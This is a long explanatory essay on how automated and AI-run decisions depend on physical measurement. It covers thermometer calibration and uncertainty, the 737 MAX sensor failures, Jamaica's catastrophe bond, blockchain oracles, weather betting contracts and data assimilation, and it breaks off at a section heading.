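# How AI-run institutions depend on physical measurement, and what happens when that link fails

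## How a physical quantity becomes a number that a machine acts on

To measure something is to compare one of its properties, such as temperature or mass, with a shared reference. Metrology is the science of doing this well. Governments, insurers, hospitals and factories routinely act on measurements. A pharmacist trusts that a tablet holds 100 milligrams of aspirin because somebody weighed the ingredients on a balance that somebody else had checked. For a long time, people took the readings, wrote them down and decided what to do about them.

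Software now does a growing share of that work. An AI-mediated institution is one in which AI systems do much of the gathering, interpreting and acting on information, and often check one another. The description fits parts of organisations better than whole ones. *When We Let Machines Decide What's True* (2026), an essay published by the United Nations University and written by its head, Tshilidzi Marwala, describes AI systems that certify shipments and pharmaceutical batches, and factory systems that work from readings of temperature, pressure, vibration and flow. Marwala names no company or agency, so his essay is better evidence for the kinds of use than for how common they are.

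Weather observation is an older and better documented case. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, publishes a guide to instruments. The opening chapter of its 2018 edition, *Chapter 1. General*, describes automatic stations that work out the "present weather" by running an algorithm over the outputs of several sensors. It also notes that the ratio of automatic to staffed stations is rising steadily. WMO (2024) has since replaced that edition. Such algorithms need not involve AI, but they took over part of the observer's job before AI arrived.

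A single air-temperature reading shows how many steps lie between the world and an automated decision. A hypothetical road authority runs a program that sends out salt trucks whenever it predicts that the road will fall below 0 °C by morning. Most of the program's data about the area comes from one weather station. The temperature value it uses can be wrong for ordinary reasons.

### At the station

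The largest errors tend to arise before any electronics are involved. The WMO recommends placing instruments on level ground with short grass, outside any hollow and well away from trees and walls. The aim is representativeness, meaning how well a reading describes the area its users care about. A station used for large-scale forecasting should typically represent an area up to 100 km around it, but a thermometer beside a car park mostly measures local conditions there.

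A site can also become unsuitable while the instrument keeps working perfectly. Trees grow or a neighbour builds a warehouse, and the readings gradually rise with nothing in the data to show when the change happened. A visitor would see the warehouse at once, which is one reason WMO asks for an inspection of every principal station at least once every two years and an up-to-date written description of its surroundings. WMO's *Siting Classification*, the first standard it issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), lets inspectors grade sites on a shared scale. Between visits, only a local observer or an analyst who compares the station with others nearby is likely to notice the change.

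Sunlight is another source of error. It barely warms the air it passes through, but a thermometer in the open absorbs it and becomes hotter than the air. Station builders therefore put the thermometer in a screen or shelter, sometimes with a fan that draws air across it. According to WMO, readings from an effective and an ineffective shelter can differ by 3 °C or more, and ISO (2007), in its standard on thermometer screens, warns of errors of up to 5 K (equal to 5 °C) even behind a screen. A screen can also cool below the temperature of the surrounding air on clear, still nights, which are the nights that matter for salting. A dead fan may not trigger an alarm, because the readings stay smooth and plausible. A technician who came to clean the screen would notice it, and a program that compared the station with its neighbours at noon and again at midnight might detect it.

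The shelter contains a transducer, a component that turns one physical quantity into another. Often it is a platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises with temperature; a common type has a resistance of 100 ohms at 0 °C and gains about 0.39 ohms per degree. According to WMO's *Chapter 2. Measurement of temperature*, the international temperature scale is based, across the range that weather covers, on platinum thermometers that laboratories calibrate at fixed points such as the freezing points of pure substances. But a wire in the field ages, and its connectors corrode. In a simple circuit, 0.4 ohms of extra resistance in a bad connector changes the output as much as one degree of warming would, and only a comparison with another thermometer would reveal the error.

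### Calibration, uncertainty and traceability

The rules for such comparisons come from the International Vocabulary of Metrology. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a group of eight international organisations, writes the vocabulary, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes it. The current edition is the third, dated 2012.

JCGM defines calibration as an operation in two steps. For a thermometer, a technician might first place it in a stirred bath beside a reference thermometer and record both readings, with their uncertainties, at several temperatures. The technician then uses these pairs of readings to make a rule for converting later readings into measurement results. If the field thermometer shows 10.3 °C where the reference gives 10.0 °C, the rule subtracts 0.3 °C from readings near that point. WMO warns against confusing calibration with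 adjustment, which manufacturers often market as "self-calibration". A device that resets itself against its own internal values has not been compared with anything outside it.

Uncertainty has a narrower meaning in metrology than in ordinary speech. JCGM's *measurement uncertainty* defines it as a non-negative number that describes the spread of values one could attribute to the quantity, "based on the information used". Because the number depends on what the people who calculated it knew, it does not include errors that nobody suspected. An uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation is called a standard uncertainty.

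JCGM defines *metrological traceability* as a property of a result whereby a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. The station's thermometer might be calibrated against a travelling standard, the travelling standard against one at a national institute, and that one to the international temperature scale. For weather purposes, WMO treats errors in the top links as negligible and estimates the uncertainty of the whole comparison, down to the field instrument, at about ±0.1 K with 95 per cent confidence if the work is good. JCGM cautions that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that nobody made a mistake.

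An uncertainty budget is the list of contributions and their sum. Take three independent ones, each as a standard uncertainty: 0.1 °C from calibration, 0.2 °C from drift in the wire and electronics, and 0.2 °C from the shelter and site. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

√(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = √0.09 = 0.3 °C

Simply adding the terms would have given 0.5 °C. Because the terms are squared, money is better spent on reducing the larger ones. A perfect calibration would lower the total only from 0.3 to about 0.28 °C, while halving the shelter term would lower it to about 0.24 °C. This arithmetic supports WMO's complaint that discussions of error sometimes treat laboratory calibration as if it determined the total.

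That sum assumes the errors are independent. If one cause drove both 0.2 °C terms together, they would add directly to 0.4 °C and the total would be about 0.41 °C. Similarly, averaging a hundred stations in a network shrinks the errors peculiar to each, but if one laboratory calibrated all of them in the same faulty bath, the 0.1 °C error from that bath stays in the average however many stations there are. An uncertainty budget also covers only the errors somebody included. This one omits the error from a dead fan that adds 3 °C, which is ten times the standard uncertainty in this example.

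Metrologists are still arguing about how to define uncertainty. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to redefine it as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement" (the measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure). About 450 people gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025, and two-thirds favoured the change, though half also wanted more justification for it. The working group on the vocabulary worried about replacing a mathematical definition with a non-mathematical one, and it kept the old wording in the draft fourth edition that JCGM sent to its members for a vote in January 2026. The choice has some bearing on automation, because a program can use a standard deviation that a logger attaches to a reading, whereas doubt, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires somebody to have it.

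### From the logger to the salt truck

At the station, a data logger measures the voltage across the platinum wire, converts each measurement to an integer and averages the samples into one observation. The rounding is usually harmless, because twelve binary digits spread over a range of 100 °C give steps of about 0.02 °C. Software and unit errors are a bigger danger. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, Schneier on Security, 2025) describes several such failures. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself in 1996 after its software converted a 64-bit velocity value to 16 bits. Three years later, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another treated the figures as newton-seconds. At a weather station, the equivalent would be a reading of "34" with no unit, which is a chilly day in Fahrenheit and a very hot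 one in Celsius. An engineer can find faults of this kind by replacing the sensor with a resistor of known value and checking the number the system reports.

The reading then travels over a radio or telephone link and may arrive late, altered or not at all. Missing data are the easiest to notice, while an old value that keeps repeating is harder to spot because the screen looks normal. Schneier and Ottenheimer, writing in Schneier on Security, trace the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which affected 55 million people, to a control-room process that failed to refresh properly. A receiving program can check how old a reading is if the sender included a timestamp.

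The value then goes through quality control. WMO asks for routine checks, at the station or at a central point, to find equipment faults as early as possible. A typical program might check whether the value is physically possible for the place, whether it has changed too much since the last one, and whether it agrees with nearby stations. These tests catch a broken wire but probably miss a bias of 1.5 °C, which is within the limits. They can also reject a correct reading when the weather is extraordinary. A duty meteorologist who reviews the rejected values can restore these correct readings, but without that review, the most surprising observations are the most likely to be lost.

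Readings that pass the checks go into a database, often without some of the information that accompanied them at the station. A user who downloads a column of temperatures may never see metadata such as the calibration history, the type of shelter and the date of the last site visit. When a service replaces an instrument, WMO recommends running the old and new ones side by side for at least a year, because otherwise the switch can look like a change in the climate. If the service skips this overlap, a climatologist is usually the one who notices, years later.

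A forecast model combines the stored reading with others to estimate the temperature of a bridge deck some kilometres away at five in the morning. Its assumptions about wind, cloud and concrete may turn a station value of 1.2 °C into an estimate of −0.4 °C for the bridge. The forecaster can test those assumptions against the next morning's readings, but only where a bridge has a sensor. Where there is no sensor, an error goes unnoticed until a driver encounters it.

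In the last step, the program compares the reading with 0 °C and acts on the result. It ignores the uncertainty in the reading unless someone designed it to take that into account. If the thermometer contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.3 °C and its errors follow a bell curve, a reading of 0.4 °C leaves roughly a 9 per cent chance that the air is below freezing, before counting other sources of uncertainty. The road authority should judge whether that chance justifies sending the trucks, given what salt and accidents cost. With a bare threshold, that decision is made without anyone having looked at the odds.

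Noticing an error may not be enough when a machine's actions take effect at once. Schneier and Ottenheimer also list the Boeing 737 MAX, on which faulty sensor data led an automated flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The pilots were better placed than anyone to see that something was wrong, but they could not save the flight.

### Accuracy, integrity, provenance and availability

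People often call data "reliable" when they mean one of four things. Accuracy, which JCGM calls *measurement accuracy*, is how closely a measured value agrees with the true one. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authority. Provenance is the record of where the data came from and what people or programs did to them. Availability means that those who need the data can get them in time. If the air is at 1.0 °C and a faulty sensor records 3.0 °C, the reading is inaccurate, but it can still have the other three properties.

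| Property | A reading that has it and lacks the other three |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | An intruder changes the 3.0 to 1.0, by luck the true value, in an unlabelled file that the program cannot open. |
| Integrity | A sealed memory card still holds the 3.0 exactly as the sensor wrote it. Nobody knows which station it came from, and it lies in a drawer. |
| Provenance | A logbook names the sensor, the minute and the clerk who changed 3.0 to 5.0 without permission. The book sits in an archive that is shut until Monday. |
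| Availability | A screen shows 5.0 every minute without a break. Somebody has altered the feed, and nobody can say where it starts. |

The cases look contrived because a real reading usually has two or three of the properties, which makes the missing one easy to overlook. A digital signature, for instance, protects a reading's integrity and supports its provenance, but it doesn't correct a wrong value. Someone can raise a temperature reading without touching the data by warming the thermometer by hand, as is suspected in a case at a Paris airport.

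Schneier on Security blurs the line further by using "integrity" broadly enough to include accuracy, and so classes the 737 MAX as a failure of "input integrity". Nothing had tampered with the aircraft's data, so its integrity was intact in the narrower sense, but the sensor was wrong. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Schneier and Ottenheimer recommend both signing sensor data cryptographically and cross-checking it across diverse input channels. Signing would have certified the faulty angle reading as genuine. Cross-checking would have shown that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but the flight-control system did not compare them.

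"Traceability" is similarly ambiguous. JCGM notes that people also use the word for the history of a document or a sample, and prefers the full term "metrological traceability" where there is a risk of confusion. A supplier who promises "fully traceable data" may mean a chain of calibrations, or only a log of which server handled the file.

### What observers saw for themselves

At a staffed weather station, the observer walked across the grass to read the thermometer. WMO's list of observers' duties also includes looking after the instruments and the site, maintaining the metadata and filling in when automatic equipment fails. In its 2018 text, WMO said that instruments existed for every standard surface element except cloud type, but that those for present weather, cloud and snow cover could not capture the full range of phenomena that human observers could. If the thermometer showed 3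 °C and the puddles had frozen, the observer had reason to distrust the thermometer without running a statistical test.

People in factories and hospitals also checked instruments against their own senses. A machine operator could hear a bearing start to fail while the vibration reading was still within limits. A nurse who saw a flat line on a heart monitor could look at the patient, find him talking and reattach the lead. Marwala, in the United Nations University essay, credits experienced metrologists with an instinct for anomalies, including results that look suspiciously clean, but he gives no measurements of how often that instinct is right. Observers also misread scales, rounded to favourite digits and missed readings in bad weather. But their mistakes usually had different causes from the instrument's, so checking one against the other could reveal errors in either.

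Cameras can restore some of the view. The programme of a 2024 instrument conference, WMO (2024), includes a research talk by Nicola Santacroce of the Swiss weather service MeteoSwiss on using deep learning to estimate visibility from existing cameras, which gives denser coverage at little extra cost. The estimate still comes from a trained model, but a person who doubts it can look at the pictures.

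Marwala wants to keep humans in the loop, but they can catch a bad measurement only if they have some other source of information. A supervisor who approves the salt trucks from a dashboard sees the same number the program uses, taken from the same sensor with a broken fan. A driver who has just crossed the bridge knows about the ice without the sensor, having seen it.

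## What it means for an automated decision to be anchored in measurement

A driver who has seen ice on a bridge can contradict a program that predicted a clear road, because the ice is there whatever the program calculated. Some instrument readings give people the same power and others don't. There is no settled name for the ones that do. As a working definition, an anchor is a measurement that

- depends on the state of the world,
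- is outside the control of those it judges,
- has a known error, and
- can overrule a model.

A measurement, unlike a forecast, changes when the thing it describes changes. If an unexpected cold front arrives overnight, the thermometer's reading falls, but yesterday's forecast for this morning stays the same. Almost every reading is computed with some model, even if it is only the formula that converts ohms to degrees, so the useful test is whether the number would have been different if the weather had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

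"Those it judges" are the people, companies or programs that gain or lose depending on the reading. A known error is a stated uncertainty based on calibration, and it can be large.

A measurement's power to overrule a model comes from an institution's rules as much as from the instrument. It means that some disagreement between readings and the model, if it is large enough or lasts long enough, forces a change in the decision or in the model. Not every reading should have this effect, since a weather service is right to throw out a report of 60 °C in Oslo. But if no reading could ever have it, the instrument would serve no purpose in the decision.

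### Hard cases

A thermometer can't anchor a bet on tomorrow's maximum temperature if one of the bettors owns it, because the owner can move it into the sun. This is true even if the thermometer responds to the air, has a fresh calibration certificate, and provides the reading that the betting exchange treats as final. It's also true if the owner is honest, because the other bettor can't confirm that. The same thermometer could be a good anchor for the road authority's decisions about salt trucks, since the owner has no money on them.

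A sealed sensor that nobody recalibrates is safe from its owner but not from age. Suppose its standard uncertainty is 0.1 °C on the day a technician closes the case. Suppose also that sensors of this type drift steadily, at rates that vary from unit to unit around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C per year. After *t* years the standard uncertainty is

√(0.1² + (0.1 × *t*)²)

which comes to about 0.14 °C after one year, 0.5 °C after five and 1.0 °C after ten. The old sensor can still anchor a decision that turns on a difference of several degrees, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether a road is just above or just below freezing. If nobody has studied the drift, the error is simply unknown. Recalibration would fix this, but someone has to break the seal to do it, and that person then has a chance to interfere. The remedy is a calibrator with no stake in the reading, which costs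 money every time.

The satellite image is a harder case. Suppose an agency uses a model to estimate how much of a district has flooded, and buys images to check the estimate. The image depends on what is on the ground, and the satellite's operator has no interest in the answer. But if the same model interprets the image, a tendency to mistake cloud shadow for water can affect both the estimate and the check, and the two will agree. The image could have shown that the model was wrong, but the flood figure the model extracts from it probably can't. Having a person look at the image could restore the check, as could using a program that other people built from different data. It is hard to say in general how different the second reader needs to be.

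### Readings that trigger a payment

Jamaica's catastrophe bond shows how a measurement can trigger a single large decision. Investors in such a bond put up money in advance and earn a return on it, but they lose some or all of it if a specified disaster occurs. The World Bank issued Jamaica's bond in 2024, and Hurricane Melissa struck the island in October 2025. AIR Worldwide, the firm responsible for the calculation, took the storm's path and central pressure, which is generally lower in stronger storms, from US National Hurricane Center reports and found that they met the bond's terms. On 7 November, the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million.

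Nobody had to count damaged houses before the payment was confirmed. The World Bank's case study *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) reports that confirmation came nine days after landfall.

This measurement meets most of the definition. Neither Jamaica nor the investors run the Hurricane Center, and the contract made its figures binding. The measurement fits less well on error, because the margin depends on how forecasters get the central pressure. When a plane can reach the storm, they use readings from instruments it drops. Otherwise they estimate the pressure largely from satellite images, with a wider margin of error.

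A payment based on air pressure doesn't necessarily match the damage. When Hurricane Beryl hit in 2024, Jamaica's prime minister declared the island a disaster area. Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing because the pressure narrowly missed the required level, according to Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025). Insurers call the gap between payout and loss "basis risk". It can occur even when the measurement is correct, because the parties agreed to base payment on something other than the loss.

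Under the replacement bond, a small difference in pressure can greatly change the payout. The World Bank (2026) priced the bond on 18 May 2026, for $200 million of cover. Its terms divide the island and surrounding waters into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If a storm's central pressure meets a box's threshold as it crosses, Jamaica receives between 30 and 100 per cent of the $200 million, on a linear scale.

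Suppose, with invented thresholds, that payouts for a box start when pressure falls below 960 hectopascals (hPa) and reach the full amount at 930. A reading of 961 would pay nothing. A reading just below 960 would pay 30 per cent, or $60 million, and each further drop of 1 hPa would add about $4.7 million. A 3 hPa error would therefore change the payment by $14 million in the middle of the scale, and by more than $60 million if it moved the reading across the 960 threshold.

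Models estimate the chance of a payout before any storm arrives. The World Bank's case study gives a 3.86 per cent chance per year that the bond makes any payout, or about 15 per cent over its four-year term if the years are independent. Investors can use that figure to judge the price. Once a hurricane crosses the grid, the reported pressure determines the payment, whatever the earlier probability was.

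### Readings that steer a machine

A catastrophe bond may need one reading in several years. The Boeing 737 MAX used readings continuously, and its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could act on a bad one within seconds. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. It took the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

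On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people aboard died, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB). In the KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's accident investigators traced a bad reading to the left sensor, which was misaligned by about 21°. Several people had had a chance to catch the misalignment.

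A repair shop had rebuilt the sensor in 2017 using a test device that could display either relative or absolute angles. The shop had no written instruction on which setting to use. KNKT concluded that the wrong setting could have introduced the bias and kept the final test from detecting it, because the shop would have used the same setting for that test. An engineer in Denpasar installed the sensor the day before the crash. Boeing later showed that the standard installation test would have revealed the misalignment, but the engineer hadn't recorded the test values, and KNKT could not determine whether the test had been done properly.

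On the next flight, the recorder logged a 21° difference between the two sensors. The pilots never saw it because a software error limited the disagreement warning to aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. The crew noticed the tail surface moving by itself, switched off its electric motor and reached Jakarta safely. Their log entry left out the continuous stall warning and the procedure that had saved them.

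The next crew therefore started with less information. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots corrected it. The software could issue another nose-down command five seconds after the pilots released the trim switch, according to a review by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020). Boeing had assumed in its hazard analysis that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds.

The first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed, to have another source. But the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transmitter, and the speed was ground speed. KNKT concluded that the crew could learn nothing new from the answers.

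The sensor met part of the definition, since it responded to the air and nobody aboard could have biased it. But its error was unknown, and the software had no way to reject a bad reading. It is dangerous to let a measurement override everything else when its own faults can't be detected.

In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people aboard (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*). The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about the role of MCAS but not about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. On either account, MCAS acted on a false angle reading from one side of the aircraft.

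Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5° or more. A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is right, so switching MCAS off is a reasonable response. The FAA also required operators to hold each sensor's vane at a set position in a fixture and check the reading before the aircraft returned to service. This compared each sensor with a reference outside the aircraft's electronics.

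### Readings that grade a forecast

A measurement that arrives too late for one decision can still improve the next. *Weather & Climate Market Update* (Brown, 2026), a daily note from the broker Interactive Brokers, compares forecasts of daily high temperatures with the temperatures later used to settle weather contracts. Over seven days, the forecasts implied by prices on the ForecastEx exchange missed by an average of 1.31 °F. The Aviation Forecast, the next best of the twelve sources, missed by an average of 1.59 °F, and in Washington it predicted 84 °F for a day that reached 89 °F. Interactive Brokers owns ForecastEx and the test lasted only a week, so the ranking deserves little weight. But the method is sound, and anyone with the same settled temperatures can repeat it.

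Forecasts that give probabilities need a different score. Meteorologists often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave frost a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if frost comes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A single miss proves little, because 70 per cent forecasts should miss three times in ten. After a hundred of them, an analyst can check whether frost came about seventy times.

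This kind of check has two weaknesses. If a weather service fills gaps in its observations with a model's output, it partly checks the model against itself, a problem that also affects AI weather models. Acting on a prediction can also destroy the evidence needed to check it. Once trucks have salted a road, its dry surface in the morning doesn't show whether ice would have formed without them. The road authority can still check the predicted air temperature, but it learns less about whether the ice prediction was right.

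### The oracle problem

All three uses depend on someone passing the reading to the people or software that will act on it. Designers of smart contracts, which are programs that move money when certain conditions hold, have had to confront this step directly. These programs run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, so every computer must be able to repeat the calculation and get the same answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that smart contracts can't fetch outside facts for themselves because a request to an outside website could return different answers at different times.

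An oracle is a service that reports facts about the outside world to a contract or program that executes automatically. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025) traces the blockchain version to Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, who proposed a trusted third party in 2011. In one example, a contract serving as a will would release the inheritance after somebody outside the system reported the death.

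The contract can verify who sent the report but not whether the event happened. The oracle signs a message by combining it with a secret key, and any computer can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. Suppose a builder has a contract that pays when rain stops work. It is pouring, but a leaf has blocked the rain gauge, which sends a signed report of 0 mm. The signature is valid, every copy of the ledger shows 0 mm, and the builder gets nothing.

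Working designs have the same limit. *A Penalty-Aware, Blockchain-based Cloud Monitoring System* (2026) describes several organisations running the same contract to confirm that stored data came from an agreed third party, but acknowledges that other participants can't verify that submitted information is correct. *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024), which deals with accounting, notes that a signature need not even lead back to an identifiable person who takes responsibility for a mistake.

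*Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a work on blockchain governance, compares a smart contract's difficulty in confirming physical events to the philosophical problem of how anyone knows about the external world. Its example is a contract that has to register a delivery of orange juice. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a person who doubts the delivery can check the loading bay, which a contract limited to its data feed cannot do.

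Combining several oracles protects against one that is broken or dishonest. Some systems also reduce the effect of extreme values. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) objects that outliers are not necessarily wrong. If a cloudburst hits only one gauge, the builder needs that gauge's reading even though it is an outlier.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* cites losses of more than $400 million in 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022. Those attacks hit financial services on blockchains, where oracles mostly report prices, so the total is weak evidence of how often physical sensors fail. The paper recommends combining AI with human oversight instead of relying on either alone. It also cites a survey in which only 15 per cent of 142 journal papers on blockchain applications considered oracles.

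Contract drafters can avoid the problem more simply by defining the event as whatever a named source reports. Jamaica's bond did this without a blockchain. The parties then have less to argue about after a storm, but any error in the source's report carries over into the payment.

### Weather contracts and Kalshi

Kalshi is a US exchange for contracts that pay if a specified event happens. On 27 August 2026, it announced an agreement for The Weather Company to supply observations for settling its weather contracts. Kalshi still designs the contracts and decides the outcomes. The companies say trading in Kalshi's climate and weather category is on course for $1.1 billion a year, up 500 per cent from a year earlier, based on Kalshi's figures. Webull, a broker, cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $564 million through July, more than in all of 2025. These figures measure trading volume, so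 they exceed the amount anyone could lose on the weather.

According to Webull, a Houston start-up called Discrete bought a position that would pay $25,000 if the city reached 103 °F in August. Suppose the true maximum was 102.7 °F and the thermometer had a standard uncertainty of 0.3 °C (0.54 °F), like the one in the road authority's example. If its errors followed a bell curve, there would be roughly a 29 per cent chance of a reading of 103 °F or more, which would trigger the payment even though the city had not reached that temperature.

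The agreement also changes who reports the temperature. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, found that Kalshi's market on New York's daily high had switched its temperature source from the National Weather Service to The Weather Company on 14 August. He also noted that The Weather Company may earn a fee when readers open Kalshi accounts through its links. That fee gives the company supplying the measurement an interest in the amount of betting, but no obvious reason to favour one side of a bet, because it doesn't depend on the temperature.

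The Weather Company says that its meteorologists review the method behind every value, whether it comes from one official station or from several sources. A combined value may be better than a single reading, particularly when a station is faulty. It is also harder for a trader to check, because there may be no single instrument whose record would confirm it.

A publisher can become an oracle without agreeing to it. FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, sued Kalshi for using its data to settle bets on flight cancellations, then dropped the case a day later. Engadget's *FlightAware dropped its lawsuit against Kalshi after just one day* reports that Kalshi had replaced FlightAware's name with "Primary Source Agency" but still linked to its website. Such a publisher may have designed its checks for travellers who want to know about delays, without considering people who could win money from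 them.

### Whether AI increases the dependence

The argument that AI makes institutions more dependent on measurement has three premises. Programs increasingly act on the output of other programs. People who used to inspect the physical thing being measured stop doing so. And many systems come to rely on the same few sources because data are easy to copy. If all this is true, more decisions depend on each remaining measurement, and fewer people can notice when it is wrong. The counterargument is that AI makes sensing and cross-checking cheaper, so institutions can rely less on any single reading.

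Many programs act on other programs' output, but that alone doesn't make errors more likely. Schneier on Security argues that people can sometimes detect bad data where autonomous systems may miss the warning signs and make the damage worse, but it offers no measured comparison of the two. The Weather Company's process suggests that automation can also help catch errors, because it checks more data than any team of clerks could check by hand. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the company's system compares observations with nearby stations and with weather-model analysis, and takes in readings from more than 400,000 personal weather stations.

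Many personal stations stand on warm roofs or in sheltered gardens, with no calibration record, and some owners may trade on the weather. These stations could help reveal a 5 °F error in an official thermometer, but they are much less useful for deciding whether Houston reached 102.7 or 103 °F. If a screen compares readings with a model but removes only physically implausible values, a surprising observation can still override the model. If an operator tightens the screen until observations must nearly match the model, the model determines the result and the instruments no longer anchor it.

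The two Lion Air flights suggest what can be lost when people no longer observe a system directly. They involved the same aircraft and the same faulty sensor on consecutive days. Before the first flight, the captain talked with the engineer about the repairs, and KNKT believes this helped him identify the problem. The second crew did not discuss the earlier faults before departure. The crews also differed in training and in how they worked together, so the comparison can't isolate the value of that conversation, but the conversation did give the captain knowledge that was missing from the sensor feed. Cheaper sensors could also have helped, as could a working disagreement warning, which needed no AI or new hardware.

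Direct observation can also be slow. Assessors who visited every damaged house in Jamaica might have arrived at a fairer payment than one based on a pressure reading, but probably not in nine days. People chose to take human judgement out of the trigger for that payment, and its speed was a benefit.

The premise about shared sources has the firmest support. AIR Worldwide worked from the National Hurricane Center's figures, and all traders in Kalshi's New York market now depend on The Weather Company's. If ten AI systems download the same temperature and agree about it, they still have only one measurement. The Weather Company draws on many instruments, which is an improvement over one station, but every settlement value now passes through that one company's processing.

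AI lowers the cost of comparing readings far more than the cost of obtaining them. A program can compare a thousand thermometers in a second, but each thermometer still needs a suitable site, a working screen and somebody to check its calibration. Institutions can spend the savings on instruments with different owners and different weaknesses, which makes comparison a strong check on errors. If they instead rely on faster comparison to replace technicians' visits, errors in the readings become harder to detect.

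## When model output takes the place of measurement

An institution saves even more money by doing without the instrument. If a model can estimate a bridge's temperature from weather stations some kilometres away, a road authority may decide that the bridge needs no sensor. The program that sends out the salt trucks will then accept the estimate just as it would a reading.

### The models inside a measurement

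One could object that nothing important has changed, because every measurement already contains a model. *A Vast Machine* (2010), the historian Paul Edwards's history of weather and climate data, makes a well-known case for this. Readings from thousands of stations don't form a global climate record by themselves, because instruments differ, stations move and most of the ocean has no stations. Scientists used models to correct the readings and fill the gaps, so every global temperature record depends partly on models. The models also depend on observations, which modellers use to set many of the values in them. Edwards did not conclude that the record was unreliable.

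A reanalysis is a gridded history of the atmosphere that a weather centre makes by passing past observations through a physical model. In a 2016 article in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*, the philosopher Wendy Parker weighed four ways a reanalysis might differ from an observation: it involves inference, it relies on forecasts, it has to recover more unknowns than the data alone can settle, and people understand its errors less well. She thought the last mattered most. A thermometer reading also involves inference, from resistance to temperature, but a calibration laboratory can estimate its likely error. Estimating the error of a reanalysis value in the middle of the Southern Ocean is much harder.

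Learned instruments make the errors even harder to identify. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes the classical instrument as a fixed, physically justified rule for turning an observation into a quantity. In a learned instrument, such as a program that infers a physical property from an image's pixels, the rule depends on the training data and modelling choices. Two such programs can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Žliobaitė doubts that explainable AI will fix this, because explaining why a program produced an output may not show that the output is a valid measurement.

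Her contrast is a little too sharp, since a laboratory can also calibrate a learned instrument by giving it known samples and recording the errors. But the results hold only for similar samples. Physicists understand why a platinum wire that is right at 0 °C and at 20 °C will be nearly right at 10 °C, but nobody can give as strong an assurance about a neural network.

A measurement still differs from a prediction in that it involves new causal contact with the thing measured. A thermometer can register a cold front that the previous evening's forecast missed, because the forecast relied only on earlier instrument readings and rules about what usually follows them.

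When a forecast and a measurement disagree, either may be closer to the truth. A good forecast can easily be more accurate than a thermometer with a broken fan, and *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) notes that many weather centres compare observations with forecasts partly to find faulty instruments. But someone first has to show that the forecast is good, using readings that did not go into it.

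### How a reading corrects a forecast

Most of the numbers that weather services call "the current weather" are part measurement and part prediction. Data assimilation combines a model's forecast with new observations to estimate the present state of a system. The result is called an analysis. Morzfeld and Hodyss (2026), in *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows*, set out the cycle: a model forecasts the present from the last analysis, new observations correct that forecast, and the corrected state becomes the start of the next forecast. For a single temperature, the correction is

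analysis = forecast + *K* × (observation − forecast)

where *K* is the forecast's variance divided by the sum of the forecast's variance and the observation's. (The variance is the square of the standard uncertainty.)

Say the forecast for the bridge is 2.0 °C with a standard uncertainty of 1.0 °C, and a thermometer there reads 1.0 °C with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C. Then *K* is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the analysis is 1.2 °C. Its uncertainty is about 0.45 °C, lower than that of either source alone.

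*K* determines how far the measurement can move the analysis away from the model's forecast. If the designers had believed the forecast was accurate to 0.25 °C, *K* would have been 0.2 and the analysis 1.8 °C. If they were wrong, the system would discard most of a correct reading. An overconfident model can therefore weaken an anchor without any change to the instrument.

Real systems do this for millions of values at once, so *K* becomes a large table of numbers. The table also lets a reading in one place correct the estimate in another, because forecast errors in neighbouring places tend to be correlated. The analysis stays close to the forecast in places far from any instrument, because few readings are available to correct it. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that physical relationships between variables fill these gaps, and that an AI model trained on the result learns the same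 relationships.

### What AI weather models learn from

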